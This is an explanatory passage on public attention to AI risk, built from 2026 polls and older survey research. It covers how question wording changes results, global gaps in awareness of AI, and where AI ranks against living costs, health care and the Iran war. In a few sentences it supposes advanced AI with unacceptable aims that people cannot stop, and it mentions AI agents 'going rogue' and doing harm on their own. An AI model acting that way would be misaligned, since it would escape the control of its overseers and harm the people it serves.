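# Public attention to AI risk and the competing concerns of daily life

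## What does it mean for the public to pay attention to AI risk?

Public attention to AI risk is the time and thought that ordinary people give to the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause. "AI risk" is a loose term that covers anything from a scam phone call to human extinction. Researchers study public attention to it mostly through surveys. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Yet when the polling company Gallup (2026) asked Americans each month from January to July to name the country's most important problem, never more than 1% mentioned advancing technology. Both figures can be right, because people can be concerned about a risk without considering it the country's most important problem.

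### Everyday harms and catastrophe

Everyday AI harms are those that people already feel or expect soon, such as job loss, higher bills, scams, false information and loss of privacy. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, said he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock and his own job gone.

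Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI kills very many people or permanently takes control from humans, with extinction as the extreme case. This might happen if companies build systems more capable than people, fail to give them acceptable aims and then cannot stop them. Someone could also use AI to make a weapon such as an engineered germ. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports a warning about such weapons from the head of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. In May 2023 the Center published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google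 DeepMind and Anthropic, but no one from Meta's leadership.

A person who tells a pollster she is "worried about AI" may have either kind of risk in mind, or both. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten US adults want their government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, which are quite different tasks. Academic research is of limited help in separating these concerns. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people in all areas, was almost absent from the empirical work. The largest group of studies asked about AI in general, without specifying a type of AI or harm.

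### From hearing about a danger to acting on it

Biały and colleagues also complain that researchers use words like perception, attitude, opinion and trust interchangeably. For AI risk, five things need separate names. Awareness is having heard of AI, or of a particular risk from it. Belief is thinking the harm is likely. Concern is saying, when asked, that one is worried. Priority, which political scientists call salience, is how high a person ranks AI against other problems. Action is whatever a person does about it, from signing a petition to changing their vote.

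Any of these can be high while the next is low. The first gap is the easiest to see, since someone can know all about runaway machines from films and still regard the idea as fiction.

Belief without much worry is stranger, but it has a well-documented precedent. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the psychologist Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Fiske combined these findings to infer that people were in effect giving themselves about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. People reported fear and worry when interviewers asked what emotions came to mind, but most of them seldom thought about the subject. A measure of concern can therefore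 miss attention altogether, because it records what people feel once an interviewer has raised the subject, while attention is largely about what comes to mind unprompted.

Surveys can find widespread concern about an issue that few people rank first, because a respondent can worry about a dozen things but give only one top priority. In April 2026, 73% of US adults called the affordability of health care a very big problem, according to Pew Research Center's *Money in politics, health care affordability rank as top national problems* (2026). In the same month, 3% of Gallup's respondents named health care as the country's most important problem. Americans are not indifferent to medical bills, so a tiny figure for AI on Gallup's question does not prove that they are indifferent to AI.

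People may consider an issue important without voting or acting on it. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, used questions from the 1980 US election study that asked voters how important each issue was to them. In theory, voters should give more weight to the issues they consider important when they judge candidates, but Niemi and Bartels found no sign that they did. Fiske found 77% support for a mutual nuclear weapons freeze, but almost no letters, donations or signatures for it. There was also no evidence that people expected their own actions to have any effect.

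The May 2023 statement shows how easily one of the five can be mistaken for another. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard talk whether they agreed with it, and noted that 70% of US voters had agreed with the same sentence in a July 2023 poll. Although the sentence contains the word "priority", agreeing with it doesn't rank AI above any other issue, since a respondent can accept any number of global priorities. Agreement is therefore better evidence of concern than of priority. Kestin and Soares sensibly asked separate questions about probability, confidence and how much people had heard before.

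### Four ways to ask

Pollsters have four common ways of finding out what worries people. They can ask people to rate one issue by itself, choose all that apply from a list, choose the top two from a list, or answer an open-ended question without a list. The best-known open-ended question is Gallup's, which asks people to name the most important problem facing the country.

Here is an invented town of ten people. The numbers show how much each problem troubles each of them, from 0 to 10.

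| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living costs | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Health care | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Crime | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| AI | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose people say they are worried about anything they score at 5 or more, and bother to tick a box on a list at 7 or more. Asked for two problems, or for one, they give their highest scores. Four pollsters who visit on the same afternoon then come away with these counts:

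| Format | Living costs | Health care | Crime | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each issue alone | 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Choose all that apply | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Choose your top two | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Most important problem, no list | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first pollster can truthfully report that 80% of the town worries about AI, more than worry about crime, even though the fourth found that nobody mentioned AI.

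Real survey results follow much the same pattern. In October 2012 the health research group KFF had one group of American voters rate nine issues and another group name their most important issue unaided. According to KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* (2012), 38% of likely voters rated the budget deficit "extremely important", while 8% named it unaided. Part of the gap arises because a list reminds people of issues they would not have thought of. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from after the 2008 election, when 58% of voters picked the economy from a list as the issue that had mattered most, and 35% named it without a list. Earlier questions can have the same effect. People who have just answered several questions about a topic are much more likely to mention it in reply to an open-ended question, so a survey about AI is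 a bad place to ask what the country's biggest problem is.

Tick-box lists have the opposite effect, because people skip some of the boxes that apply to them. Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only 'Select Some That Apply'* found that questions asked one at a time drew 8 percentage points more "yes" answers on average than a list did, though the items ranked in nearly the same order either way. But those items were concrete events, such as losing a job. The gap was 34 points for a vaguer item, whether "honor and duty" were the respondent's core values, and worry about AI is probably closer to that kind.

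*On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) argues that the open-ended question mixes up how much an issue matters to a person with how badly things are going. In its model, each issue's score is its importance multiplied by the distance between what the person wants and what she has, and she names the issue with the highest score. Suppose she gives AI a weight of 0.5 and living costs 0.3, but living costs are 4 points away from where she wants them and AI, which has not hurt her yet, is only 1 point away. The scores are 0.5 for AI and 1.2 for living costs, so she answers "living costs", although AI matters more to her. Her answer can also change because of other issues. If rents fell and every score for living costs in the invented town dropped by five points, person 4 would name AI without having become any more worried about it. Asking for the most important "issue" instead of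 "problem" does not solve this, because *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that the two wordings draw strikingly similar answers.

The words "this country today" also affect the answers. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly gave people different versions of the question. With the usual wording, 1% named global warming or the environment and 49% named the economy or unemployment. When people were asked instead which problem would be the most serious for the world in the future if nothing was done to stop it, the figures were 25% and 10%. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in ten years could therefore honestly answer "inflation" to the usual question.

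Finally, the results depend on how pollsters sort the answers. Gallup has one category for technology and another for unemployment and jobs, and it could easily count a truck driver who says that machines will take his work in the second. Narrower categories also make every figure smaller. In WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, the most common term, "inflation", never came from more than 7.5% of respondents. A figure of 1% for AI looks larger beside 7.5% than beside 49%.

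### Who answers

Any sample differs from the population by chance. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,200 people and a share of 50%, that is 2.8 points. Gallup reports 4 points for its 1,200 interviews because it counts some people more than others to match the population, and this weighting adds uncertainty. A move from 1% to 2% for AI on the open-ended question amounts to about a dozen people, and chance could easily produce it. Comparisons between rich and poor are also much less certain than the headline figure, because only 287 people in Gallup's July sample had incomes below $50,000, which gives a margin of nearly 6 points even before weighting.

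Interviewing more people does not help if they are unrepresentative of the public, and the Harvard audience is an extreme case. Before the talk, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares attribute much of this to who chooses to attend such an event.

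Ordinary polls have a milder version of the problem, and it varies by class. In July, Gallup interviewed 557 college graduates and 304 people with a high-school education or less by telephone, then weighted them to count as 412 and 433. Online panels add another barrier, since people without a device or a connection never see the invitation, and people who pay for data by the megabyte or work two jobs have good reason to ignore it. For one experiment, Yeager and colleagues used a panel recruited by interviewers who visited a random sample of addresses. Its members received a free laptop and, if they needed it, free internet at home. For another experiment, the researchers used a commercial online panel, where 2.1% of the 164,091 people invited took part. The company matched that sample to the census on income and education, but low earners with broadband and time for surveys are a doubtful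 substitute for those with neither.

Both panels showed much the same effect of wording, so a skewed sample need not distort every result. The skew matters far more when the question is whether poor people pay less attention to AI, because they are the people missing from the data. Agree-or-disagree questions can distort the same comparison. Pew Research Center warns that less educated respondents are more inclined to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, which would make them look more worried than they are.

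### No room for AI?

A common explanation for AI's low ranking is that people busy with rent, food and safety have no room for questions about advanced AI. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, argues more generally that the importance of any issue is relative because everyone has limited time, resources and "mental bandwidth".

The explanation combines a factual claim with several claims about cause. The factual claim, that people give AI less attention, has two possible meanings. It could mean that most people, rich or poor, give AI less attention than the cost of living, or that people in hardship give AI less attention than comfortable people do. The first could be true even if the second is false, and only the second is specifically about people in hardship.

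People might rank AI risk low because money troubles use up the mental capacity needed to think about a distant danger, or because one worry pushes out another, whatever a person earns. But they might also do so for reasons that have little to do with money, such as never having heard the argument, not believing it, thinking the danger is far off, or seeing nothing they could do about it. Attitudes to nuclear war are a reason not to settle on hardship as the explanation too quickly, because comfortable people did not worry much about that danger either. Fiske found that Americans' beliefs about nuclear war differed surprisingly little by income, and that worry did not vary dramatically by social class.

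## Who has heard about AI, and who has not?

People who have never heard of AI cannot worry about it, whatever they earn, so it makes sense to count them before asking how hardship affects the mind. Internet access gives a rough first estimate, since AI products and much of the news about them are online.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and two billion do not. The share online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. Worldwide, 82% of city dwellers and 63% of rural people use the internet, as do 79% of men and 74% of women.

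Lack of coverage explains little of this. While 24% of people are offline, only about 3% live out of reach of a 3G or better signal, so at least 21% could connect if they had the means, the skills and the wish to. Price is a more likely obstacle. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average national income per person, compared with 1.2% for the world as a whole. Only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. Data use there is also much lower, at about 3.4 gigabytes a month per mobile broadband subscription, compared with 20 in rich countries.

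The gap between men and women in mobile internet use is much wider in some regions than the world average. *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026), from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, draws on more than 16,000 face-to-face interviews in 14 low- and middle-income countries and uses models to estimate figures for the rest. In sub-Saharan Africa, 35% of women used mobile internet in 2025. They were 26% less likely to use it than men, which implies that about 47% of men did. The share of women using it had risen from 23% in 2017, but the number of women without it also grew, from 211 million to 226 million.

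Poverty and schooling matter within countries too. Afrobarometer's *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025), from a research network that surveys Africans about public life, found that four in ten respondents never use the internet, and the share is much higher among poorer and less educated people. People who are offline can still hear about AI on the radio or from relatives in the city, so finding out whether they have requires asking them.

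### Hearing about AI

The best recent comparison is *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), which reports on a Pew Research Center survey that asked adults in 25 countries how much they had heard or read about AI. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 5,023 in the United States that June. Outside the United States, it interviewed people by telephone in 13 mostly rich countries and face to face in ten others, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, and used a mainly online panel in Australia.

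In the median country, 34% had heard a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing at all. The table below shows ten of the 25 countries. The last column is 100% minus the other three, so it includes small rounding errors.

| Country | A lot (%) | A little (%) | Nothing at all (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53 | 36 | 11 | 0 |
| France | 52 | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| United States | 47 | 48 | 5 | 0 |
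| South Africa | 30 | 31 | 34 | 5 |
| South Korea | 21 | 57 | 21 | 1 |
| Mexico | 19 | 53 | 27 | 1 |
| Indonesia | 18 | 36 | 43 | 3 |
| Nigeria | 17 | 44 | 32 | 7 |
| India | 14 | 32 | 35 | 19 |
| Kenya | 12 | 36 | 49 | 3 |

The median of 14% counts every country equally, so Greece has the same weight as India, which has roughly a billion adults. It therefore doesn't measure the share of humanity that has never heard of AI. In India, 35% had never heard of it, which comes to some 350 million people, about the population of the United States. Another 19% of Indians gave no answer, and if none of them had heard of AI either, India's share would be 54%. The survey also left out the world's poorest countries, since all 25 it covered are high- or middle-income.

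Awareness of AI rises with national income. Across 25 countries, the correlation between economic output per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI was 0.81 (1 would be a perfect straight line). Differences in income therefore go along with about two thirds of the variation between these countries. Richer countries also have more schools and better connections, and the correlation cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of income. Some countries also don't fit the pattern. South Africans were as likely as Spaniards to have heard a lot (30%), and South Koreans were less than half as likely as the Japanese.

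South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council ran a second survey there, interviewing over 3,000 people in person across all nine provinces, each in their preferred official language. *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025), The Conversation's interview with two of the researchers, reports that about 37% had never heard of AI and 36% had heard of it but knew very little, which leaves 27% who claimed to know more. Pew's figures are very close, at 34% for "nothing at all" and 30% for "a lot". This is reassuring because the two organisations asked different questions of different people.

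Surveys of city dwellers can greatly overstate how many Indians have heard of AI. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* reports that the research firm Forrester found that 95% of urban Indians knew about AI, compared with 65% of Australians. In Pew's survey, 46% of Indians had heard at least a little about AI, compared with 97% of Australians. The lower Australian figure in Forrester's survey suggests that it asked a harder question than Pew did, so the high Indian figure probably reflects who lives in cities like Mumbai and Delhi and shouldn't be extended to villages.

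Nothing comparable exists for most of Africa, and this may not change soon. Afrobarometer (2026) began a new round of surveys in July 2026, which will cover up to 40 countries by the end of 2027. Its interviewers visit a random sample of adults in person, which is what a study of awareness would need. The network announced new questions on democratic resilience, Africa's place in international politics, financial inclusion and populism, but did not mention AI.

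### Age, schooling and sex

In rich countries, young people have heard far more about AI than older people. Among Greeks, 68% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about it, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over. In South Korea, the figures were 52% and 6%. The gap is small in countries where few people have heard much. In Kenya, the figures were 14% and 7%, so Kenyans under 35 were less likely to have heard a lot than Greeks aged 50 and over.

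In all 25 countries, people who use the internet almost constantly were more likely than others to have heard a lot about AI. In Poland, 68% of these users had, compared with 26% of others. Men reported more awareness than women in about half of the countries. Hungary had one of the largest differences, with 49% of men and 27% of women saying they had heard a lot. Men may also be more willing to say so, and a question about how much people have heard does not measure confidence and knowledge separately.

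Education has a similar effect in most of the countries, but Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) caution in *AI awareness around the world*, a chapter of the same study, that people with less schooling were less likely to answer at all in some places. Pew also sets a higher threshold for counting someone as more educated in rich countries, so a person whose education ended with secondary school counts as more educated in Kenya but less educated in Germany.

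The chapter doesn't compare rich and poor households within a country. Schooling is a fair but imperfect substitute for income, since a retired builder with a paid-off house falls into the less educated group and a graduate with heavy debts falls into the more educated one. Pew's results make it likely that poorer people have heard less about AI, but they can't show whether the reason is lack of money, lack of schooling or age.

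In June 2025, only 5% of Americans had heard nothing about AI. A year later, the polling company Verasight found that about 68% of Americans saw news about AI at least weekly, while 12% had seen none in the past month, though they may have heard of AI before then. Lack of awareness therefore can't explain why so few Americans call AI the country's most important problem. In Kenya, where half of adults had heard nothing about AI, it could be much of the reason.

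### Opinions without awareness

The widest survey of opinion about AI, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), is older. Gallup interviewed 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories for the Foundation, a British safety charity. Interviewers said that there are now "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", and asked whether these would mostly help or mostly harm people in the country over the next 20 years. If people asked what this meant, interviewers told them to answer as they understood it or to say they had no opinion. They did not ask whether people had heard of AI.

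Worldwide, 39% said "mostly help" and 28% said "mostly harm", while 22% had no opinion and 8% did not know or refused to answer. The results suggest that the last two groups differ and may not both consist of people who had not heard of AI. People with and without internet access were almost equally likely to have no opinion (22% and 23%), but "don't know" was three times as common among those without access (15% against 5%). People with no opinion may have thought about AI and not made up their minds. In Iceland, where access to technology is widespread, 36% fell into one of these two groups.

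The answers of people who did take a side are a more serious problem. Six in ten of those without internet access took a side, and they leaned slightly towards harm. In Kenya, 57% said in 2021 that AI would mostly harm people. Yet in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT came out, only 48% of Kenyans told Pew that they had heard even a little about AI. The samples and questions differ, but many Kenyans in 2021 were very likely reacting to the phrase "machines or robots" rather than to anything they had heard about before. Their answers still have some value, because distrust of thinking machines could well shape how people respond when they do hear about AI. But a high figure for expected harm in a poor country is weak evidence that people there have been paying attention to AI.

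In South Korea, by contrast, only 14% of people lacked a view in 2021, and 70% expected AI to help, the most favourable balance in the world. Yet in 2025 only 21% said they had heard a lot about AI. Perhaps South Koreans set a higher bar for "a lot" because AI is in the news every day and they compare themselves with the better-informed people around them. If so, the 57% who said they had heard "a little" may know more than many people elsewhere who chose "a lot".

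The World Risk Poll cannot show what has changed since ChatGPT's release, because the 2023 and 2025 polls did not include the question about AI. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) lists the full questionnaires.

### Using AI

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven. About two billion people have no internet at all, and roughly five billion more are online but don't use ChatGPT in a given week, though some of them use a rival.

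Reports on AI often treat use and awareness as the same thing. CW Pakistan's *Only 15 Percent Of Pakistanis Have Used AI Tools* (2026), a technology magazine's article on a Gallup Pakistan survey, says that the other 85% "remain unaware" of AI chatbots. That 85% appears to be simply everyone who has not used one. Among Pakistanis with higher education, 52% had used AI tools, and by the same logic the other 48% would never have heard of them, which is not believable. The figures for use are still informative. Only 8% of less educated Pakistanis had used AI, and use fell from 26% among people under 30 to 10% among those in their thirties.

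People can also use AI, or be subject to it, without knowing. South African banks and health services use it for credit scoring and medical care, and social media companies use it to moderate posts, often out of public view. A woman denied a loan because of an automated score may truthfully tell an interviewer that she has never heard of AI.

Using AI knowingly doesn't teach anyone much about its dangers either. A student who does her homework with ChatGPT every evening soon finds out that it makes mistakes, and she may start to wonder about her job prospects. But her homework doesn't lead her to the argument that people could lose control of later systems. That argument is about machines that do not exist yet, so she has to read or hear it from someone else. Although the 1.2 billion figure is a good measure of how far the product has spread, it is a poor guide to how many people have encountered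 the case for catastrophic risk.

### Knowing the argument for catastrophe

How many people have heard why a scientist might fear advanced AI is the hardest of these questions to answer. Neither Pew nor Lloyd's Register Foundation asked it. A simple test would be to ask whether people recognise terms such as "superintelligence" (AI far more capable than any human) or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but the review by Biały and colleagues found that researchers have rarely studied the subject. The test could also overcount, because someone may know "superintelligence" from a film, or "AGI" from a company's promises to investors, without having heard the reasons for fear.

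Economic fears about AI were central in South Africa, where people worried that machines would replace or devalue them and that scammers would target them. They were also uneasy about data privacy and what their children might see on social media, and they wanted limits on care by unsupervised machines. The Conversation reports that they were less concerned about technology taking over than about how to use it or get access to it at all, and this fear of being left out is almost the opposite of the fear that companies will build too much AI.

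The World Risk Poll's open-ended question is of limited help here. Interviewers in more than 120 countries ask people to name the greatest source of risk to their safety in daily life, then sort the answers into about two dozen categories, including drowning, cooking accidents and "Internet/technology related risks". There is no category for AI, so a fear of AI escaping human control would probably be grouped with a fear of identity theft. The words "in your daily life" also discourage answers about the future, much as "this country today" does in Gallup's question.

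Language makes awareness harder to measure. The South African researchers say that the country has no shared language in which to understand AI or question its use. If interviewers use only the term "artificial intelligence", or a translation of it, they underestimate awareness because they miss people who know AI by another name. If they describe AI instead, as in the World Risk Poll, they overestimate awareness because they collect opinions from people who had never heard of it before the interview.

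Language is probably also a barrier to learning about AI, though its effect is hard to separate from that of schooling, since people who read English or another major language easily have usually spent longer in school. People can try a chatbot with a few words, but the debate about catastrophic risk is harder to follow because the argument about control depends on ideas that are unfamiliar even to native English speakers. Formal teaching about AI reaches hardly anyone so far. Most South Africans who learn about AI do so through social media, 4% through formal education and 2% through work or professional training. The researchers would like teaching to start from people's daily concerns, and they point to a play about a robot, *The Final Spring*, which the University of the Western Cape created with a theatre company and a high school.

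## How does AI rank against living costs, health care and war?

In American polls from 2026, AI ranks below living costs and health care whenever people compare them. The gap depends on how many issues they can choose. AI scores about three quarters as high as prices when people can say they are very concerned about every issue, but less than a tenth as high when they can choose only two.

### The American polls

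The highest figure for AI comes from a poll that asked only about AI. In September, after public warnings about AI agents going rogue, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans whether they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It found that 73% were concerned, 38% very and 35% somewhat. The word "could" makes it easy to say yes, since a person who puts the chance at one in fifty may well be somewhat concerned. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a report by the American magazine The Argument on its own poll of 3,008 registered voters, found that far fewer people, 27%, thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

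Other pollsters asked people to rate each item on a list that included AI. In a Fox News poll in March, 66% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned about AI. That was well below inflation (86%) and health care (81%), level with the prospect of an Iranian nuclear bomb, and slightly above antisemitism (63%). Pew Research Center's *While Americans continue to be very concerned about the cost of healthcare* (2026) covers only economic issues. In July, 49% of adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. That was below the cost of health care, food, housing, gasoline and electricity, but above people being unable to find work (44%) and the stock market (18%).

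The figure for AI is even lower when people are asked about their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. The survey found that 35% of adults considered AI one of the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 84% for the cost of living. Respondents could evidently choose several issues, since the shares for five of them add up to 337%.

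Few voters choose AI when they can name only one or two top issues. In June, the polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) gave voters a list of 16 issues and asked for the biggest and second biggest. AI was in the top two for 4% of them. The share was also 4% in July, in results for the same question published by the news site Puck (2026). In The Argument's poll, the figure was 6%. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in contested districts to choose one top priority for Congress, and 1% chose AI.

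Two pollsters asked people to name an issue without giving them a list to choose from. Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters which issue they would most like to hear candidates for Congress talk about. Economic issues came first with 29%, and AI did not reach the 4% needed to appear in the published results. When Gallup asked in July about the most important problem facing the country, 28% named an economic problem and under 0.5% named technology, or fewer than six people out of 1,200. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, its running record of the monthly results, shows technology at 1% in both August and September.

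The table lists these polls from the least to the most demanding question. All figures are percentages, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Question | Poll (2026) | AI on the list? | AI | Living costs | Health care | War with Iran or in the Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | No list | 73 | – | – | – |
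| Is extinction by AI likely? | The Argument, May–June | No list | 27 | – | – | – |
| Rate each issue | Fox News, March | Yes | 66 | 86 | 81 | – |
| Rate each economic issue | Pew Research Center, July | Yes | 49 | 66 | 69 | – |
| Which issues are important to your vote? | AP-NORC, in EconoTimes, October | Yes | 35 | 84 | 69 | 64 |
| Choose your top two | The Argument, May–June | Yes | 6 | – | – | – |
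| Choose your top two | Echelon Insights, June | Yes | 4 | 46 | 13 | – |
| Choose your top two | Puck, July | Yes | 4 | 45 | 13 | – |
| Choose one priority for Congress | Navigator Research, May | Yes | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| Name one issue for candidates | Pew Research Center, July | No list | under 4 | 15 | 5 | – |
| Name the most important problem | Gallup, July | No list | under 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
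| Name the most important problem | Gallup, September | No list | 1 | 13 | 3 | 7 |

The living costs column shows the closest matching item from each poll, such as inflation for Fox News and the price of food and consumer goods for Pew's July ratings.

### Reading the table

The polls in the AI column asked different questions about different dangers, so the range from 73% to under 0.5% does not show a decline. Gallup's July figure is also older than Quinnipiac's September one. Quinnipiac and The Argument asked about catastrophic AI risk, Pew's list was about the economy, and most of the other lists used only the term "artificial intelligence". Quinnipiac's respondents also differed on which danger concerned them more, with 52% choosing people using AI to harm humanity and 33% choosing AI agents doing harm on their own.

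Pew's two questions allow the most direct comparison because both were in the same survey, on 6–12 July. Nearly half of adults were very concerned about AI in the economy, but fewer than 4% of voters named AI as the issue they most wanted to hear about. The drop was just as steep for health care, from 69% who were very concerned about its cost to 5% who most wanted to hear about it, so the results do not show that concern about AI is unusually shallow.

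Comparing AI with other issues within each row is more informative than comparing AI's figures across rows. On Fox News' list, about 1.3 voters were very worried about inflation for each one very worried about AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 2.4 people counted living costs as important to their vote for each one who counted AI. When voters could choose only two issues, the ratio was about 11 to 1. Presumably most people who worry about AI worry more about prices and run out of choices before they get to AI.

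Health care's lead over AI grows much more slowly. Its share is 1.2 times AI's on Fox News' list, twice AI's in AP-NORC's poll and about three times AI's when voters choose two issues. It is also about three times AI's in Gallup's September results, but that ratio is very rough because Gallup rounded one of the shares to 1%. AI is much closer to health care than to living costs.

Even a war that the United States has been fighting, and that is in the news every day, can score low in polls, so a low score for AI is weak evidence that people have dismissed it. In AP-NORC's October poll, 64% counted the Iran war as important to their vote. In the same month, 47% of registered voters told Gallup that the situation in Iran was extremely important to their vote for Congress. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the war was among the three leading issues in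 that survey, with the economy and health care. Yet only 7% of Americans named war in the Middle East as the country's most important problem in September. In Navigator Research's May survey, 2% of voters in contested districts made the conflict their one priority for Congress, just a point more than chose AI.

AI competes for public attention with political concerns as well as living costs. In Gallup's September poll, 30% of Americans named the government or poor leadership as the most important problem, more than twice the share who named inflation or the cost of living. Immigration was named by 10%, and 72% named at least one problem that Gallup does not class as economic. In Puck's July figures, 30% of voters put political corruption among their top two issues, and 19% put the state of democracy there. These results are evidence against the simplest version of the idea that people are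 too busy making ends meet to think about AI, since many of them name other problems that aren't household expenses.

### Extinction and the top two

The Argument asked the same voters about extinction by AI and about their top issues, so its results can show whether the two answers go together. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction was likely, and a quarter thought so but did not put AI in their top two issues. That leaves only about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who expect extinction. Another 4% of all voters put AI in their top two but did not think extinction likely, which is between 5% and 6% of the remaining 73%.

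These shares are all rounded, so the difference is too small to rely on. Voters who expect AI to destroy humanity seem hardly any more likely to rank it among the two biggest issues, which is much stranger than its low ranking.

The magazine's headline that these voters "don't care" is an overstatement, however. Someone who fears extinction but chose the cost of living and the state of democracy has shown only that those two issues matter more to them.

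### Who decides what is on the list

AI's absence from older rankings is poor evidence of what voters thought at the time, because pollsters may not have offered it as an answer. Navigator Research ran its survey four times between February 2025 and February 2026 without AI among the answers, then added it in May 2026. Pew did not include AI when it asked about economic worries in January 2026, but did in July.

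Even when Echelon Insights listed AI among 16 issues, only 4% of voters chose it. Forgetting about AI can't be the main reason so few choose it, because these voters saw it on the list and preferred other issues.

### Which figure is the best guide to votes?

A vote forces a choice between issues, much as a top-two question does. Someone may prefer one candidate's position on AI and the other's on prices, but she can vote for only one of them. Questions that make issues compete should therefore predict votes better than questions about how concerned people are, though there is little direct evidence for this.

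Ratings of importance did this poorly in the 1980 election study that Niemi and Bartels used. One problem is that nearly everyone calls some issues important. If 85% of people say the economy matters to their vote, that answer barely distinguishes one voter from another. Some people may also give high ratings more freely than others. Saad reports that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, so a high rating for any single issue may partly reflect who is rating it.

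Inflation is the best recent case for asking people to choose the most important issue. In October 2024, 24% of Americans told the polling company YouGov that it was inflation. *Affordability concerns are even more important to voters than in 2024*, an article on the polling site FiftyPlusOne, reports that high inflation and the state of the economy were among the top reasons voters then elected Donald Trump. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation has led its list for four years and reached a new high in importance in October 2026.

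But inflation also comes top when Fox News asks people to rate every issue, so the 2024 election cannot show which kind of question predicts better. AI would make a better test because the two kinds of question give such different results. In 2026, 35% of adults called AI important to their vote, while about 4% of voters ranked it in their top two issues. A researcher would need to ask the same people both questions and then find out how they voted. Without such a study, 4% is probably the safer estimate of the share of voters AI could sway, and 35% may be a fair estimate of the share who would listen to a candidate who talked about it.

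Even 4% could matter. In July, only 2% of voters ranked abortion among their top two issues, and 2% ranked gun rights there, yet candidates do not treat either issue as safe to ignore. An even smaller group can decide a close race if its members vote on the issue and the candidates differ on it. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, warns that polls taken before an event can understate its effect. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, he says, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the court had done it. He expects AI to remain a theoretical danger for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

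Senior congressional staff expect AI to matter little to voters in the midterm elections. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them to choose the three issues that would matter most to voters, and 93% chose inflation and living costs, 37% chose health care, and 6% chose AI or data centers. Democratic staff were much more likely than Republican staff to choose health care (55% and 20%), but the two groups barely differed on AI (7% and 5%). Staff may be wrong about voters, but lawmakers could easily act on these guesses anyway. Voters seem to have similar priorities. Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) reports that voters from both major parties wanted this focus in an October AP-NORC poll.

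### Britain and the rest of the world

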